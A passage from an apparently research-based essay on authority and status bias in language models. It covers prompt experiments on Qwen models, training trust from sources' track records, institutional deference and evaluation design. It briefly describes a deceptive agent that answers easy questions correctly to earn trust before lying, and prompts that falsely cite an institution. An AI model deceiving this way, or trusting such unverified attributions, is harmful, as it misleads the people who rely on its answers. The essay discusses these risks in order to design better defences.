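| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts as a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The structured record and a weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The restated facts were already in the scenario, so the larger models became more sensitive without any new information. Setting the facts out by source, rather than in prose, made no reliable difference to the use of records. The principle made the largest difference, adding 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B over the structured record alone. It was an instruction to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, to treat repeated reports of one observation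 as not independent, and not to let the order of the text decide the matter. It gave no numerical weights and favoured neither answer.

Every prompt with the principle also contained the structured record, so the experiment can't show whether the principle would work in an ordinary prompt, where the records may be several pages earlier.

The 9-billion-parameter model hardly used the sources' records under any version, although it could usually identify the source with the better record. It evidently applied part of the principle, because its response to a separate observation rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. Zhang and colleagues' results don't explain why advice about independence worked on this model but advice about past reliability didn't.

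Longer prompts also had side effects. Irrelevant text alone reduced the influence of presentation order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 points to 16.0, but in the 9-billion-parameter model it raised that influence from 16.7 to 34.9. Without the irrelevant text as a control, a developer might have credited the facts or the principle with changes that any extra paragraph would produce. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts also changed the effect of repeating a report from +1.2 points to −26.2. Repetition apparently began to count against a claim, although repeating a claim provides neither new evidence for it nor a reason to doubt it.

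The additions to the prompt changed how the models weighed uncertain evidence but did not stop them from accepting conclusive evidence. When a trusted record settled the question, all three models answered correctly every time under every version of the prompt.

These results are the most encouraging evidence that a prompt can make a model use track records. They are less direct evidence about status because the sources had no titles, and a model might give records 65 points of influence and still give "Professor" as much weight as before. The disputed scenarios also had no correct answer, so we don't know whether greater sensitivity to track records would make the models more accurate. Telling a model what to use seems safer than telling it what to avoid, since Vijjini and colleagues' instruction to avoid authority bias made GPT-5 resist nearly everyone.

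### Training trust from past accuracy

Training could make the habit permanent, so the prompt wouldn't need a reminder. Zhou and colleagues worked on this in 2026 with Epistemic Context Learning. According to Guan, their work shows that models can calibrate their trust in peers from the history of their interactions. That history gives a model evidence about the particular agent to use in place of a general reputation, as the radio lessons did for the boys who watched them.

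Whether such training would also reduce the weight of titles depends on the examples. In the earlier case, the two sources are right 80 and 60 per cent of the time, and a model that follows their records is right in 73 per cent of disagreements. If the source with the better record also has the higher title in nine examples out of ten, a model that uses only titles is right in .9 × .73 + .1 × .27 = 68 per cent. Using the records then improves accuracy by less than five points, and training may never teach the model to do it. If the titles are assigned at random, following them is right only half the time, and using the records improves accuracy by 23 points.

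Random titles also have a drawback. They teach the model that a title never carries information, but a physician's title is relevant to a question about chest pain. Training examples should therefore include questions with relevant credentials and no records, as well as questions where someone with an irrelevant title contradicts a long record.

A model that trusts sources with good track records also gives dishonest sources a reason to build one. An agent could answer a thousand easy questions correctly and then lie about an important one. Its high average accuracy would be weak evidence that the last answer was true. Giving more weight to difficult and important questions in the record would help, but someone would have to judge how difficult and important each question was.

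### How much deference institutions deserve

A model could use all of these remedies and still defer to institutions quite often. The main argument for letting it do so is that most sources have no track record and most claims take too much work to check. A civil registry works from birth certificates, and its name is evidence of that procedure. A model that ignores the name loses that evidence. Institutions are also harder to multiply than people, since one person can open a thousand social media accounts to outvote an honest witness but can't set up a thousand civil registries.

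However, anyone can type "according to the civil registry". Deferring to an institution named in a prompt protects the model only if something outside the prompt has confirmed the attribution. This is a good argument for checking where documents come from, and it weakens the case for trusting unverified names.

Shared errors are a more serious objection. If ten newspapers reprint a report from an agency that is right nine times in ten, together they justify a log-odds shift of 2.2, the same as the agency's report alone. Counting each paper as separate evidence would give 22. A model that defers to each prestigious outlet separately can thus assign near-certainty to a single mistake, and if millions of people consult that model, they all receive the same mistake. The remedy is to count independent observations, and the model can still give weight to the agency's report.

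Deference can also lead a model to dismiss the person with first-hand knowledge. If the harbour authority publishes last year's timetable, the deckhand may be the only one who knows that the ferry now leaves an hour later. The model can give the official time and mention the disagreement, which helps a visitor who reads the answer but doesn't help when an agent books the ferry and nobody sees the deckhand's claim.

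The argument for deferring to an institution is strongest when the institution has a procedure for checking the kind of claim in dispute. This is a reason to trust a registry about birthdays but not about paintings. It is also a reason to trust a deckhand over an office with an old timetable about today's sailing times, because the deckhand works on the boat and has better access to them. On this view, an institution's name counts as a relevant credential, and any prestige beyond that should carry no weight.

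### Checking that only the excess weight has gone

A fall in the influence of titles can't show that a remedy worked, because a model that ignores every source has no status bias. The table gives the weights, in log-odds, that four hypothetical models place on three kinds of information. The justified weight of the relevant credential is ln(.34/.09) = 1.33, based on the example of the professor and the deckhand on medical questions. The justified weight of the record is 0.98, based on the earlier example of sources that are right 60 and 80 per cent of the time.

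| Model | Irrelevant title | Relevant credential | Better record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| Ignores all sources | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcorrected | −0.60 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Excess weight removed | 0 | 1.33 | 0.98 |

Testing only irrelevant titles can't distinguish the second model from the fourth. Adding records would detect the second but miss a model that had also stopped giving weight to physicians' claims about medicine. All three columns are therefore necessary, and there is no evidence on the last two for Kumar and Chopra's removal of an authority direction.

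A relevant credential should also matter less as the record of past answers grows. A model that gives the credential the same weight when the record has ten answers as when it has a thousand isn't calibrated, even if the weight is right on average.

Reporting results in log-odds would show whether a remedy mostly makes the model resist all advice, as the instruction to GPT-5 did. Researchers should measure accuracy on disputes in which the high-status source is right about as often as it is in real use. If the professor is always wrong in the test, for example, a model can get a perfect score by distrusting professors.

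The test should also include titles and subjects that the remedy never used, some of them placed where a reader would barely notice them. Otherwise, a model that has learned only to ignore "Professor" beside a name could pass.
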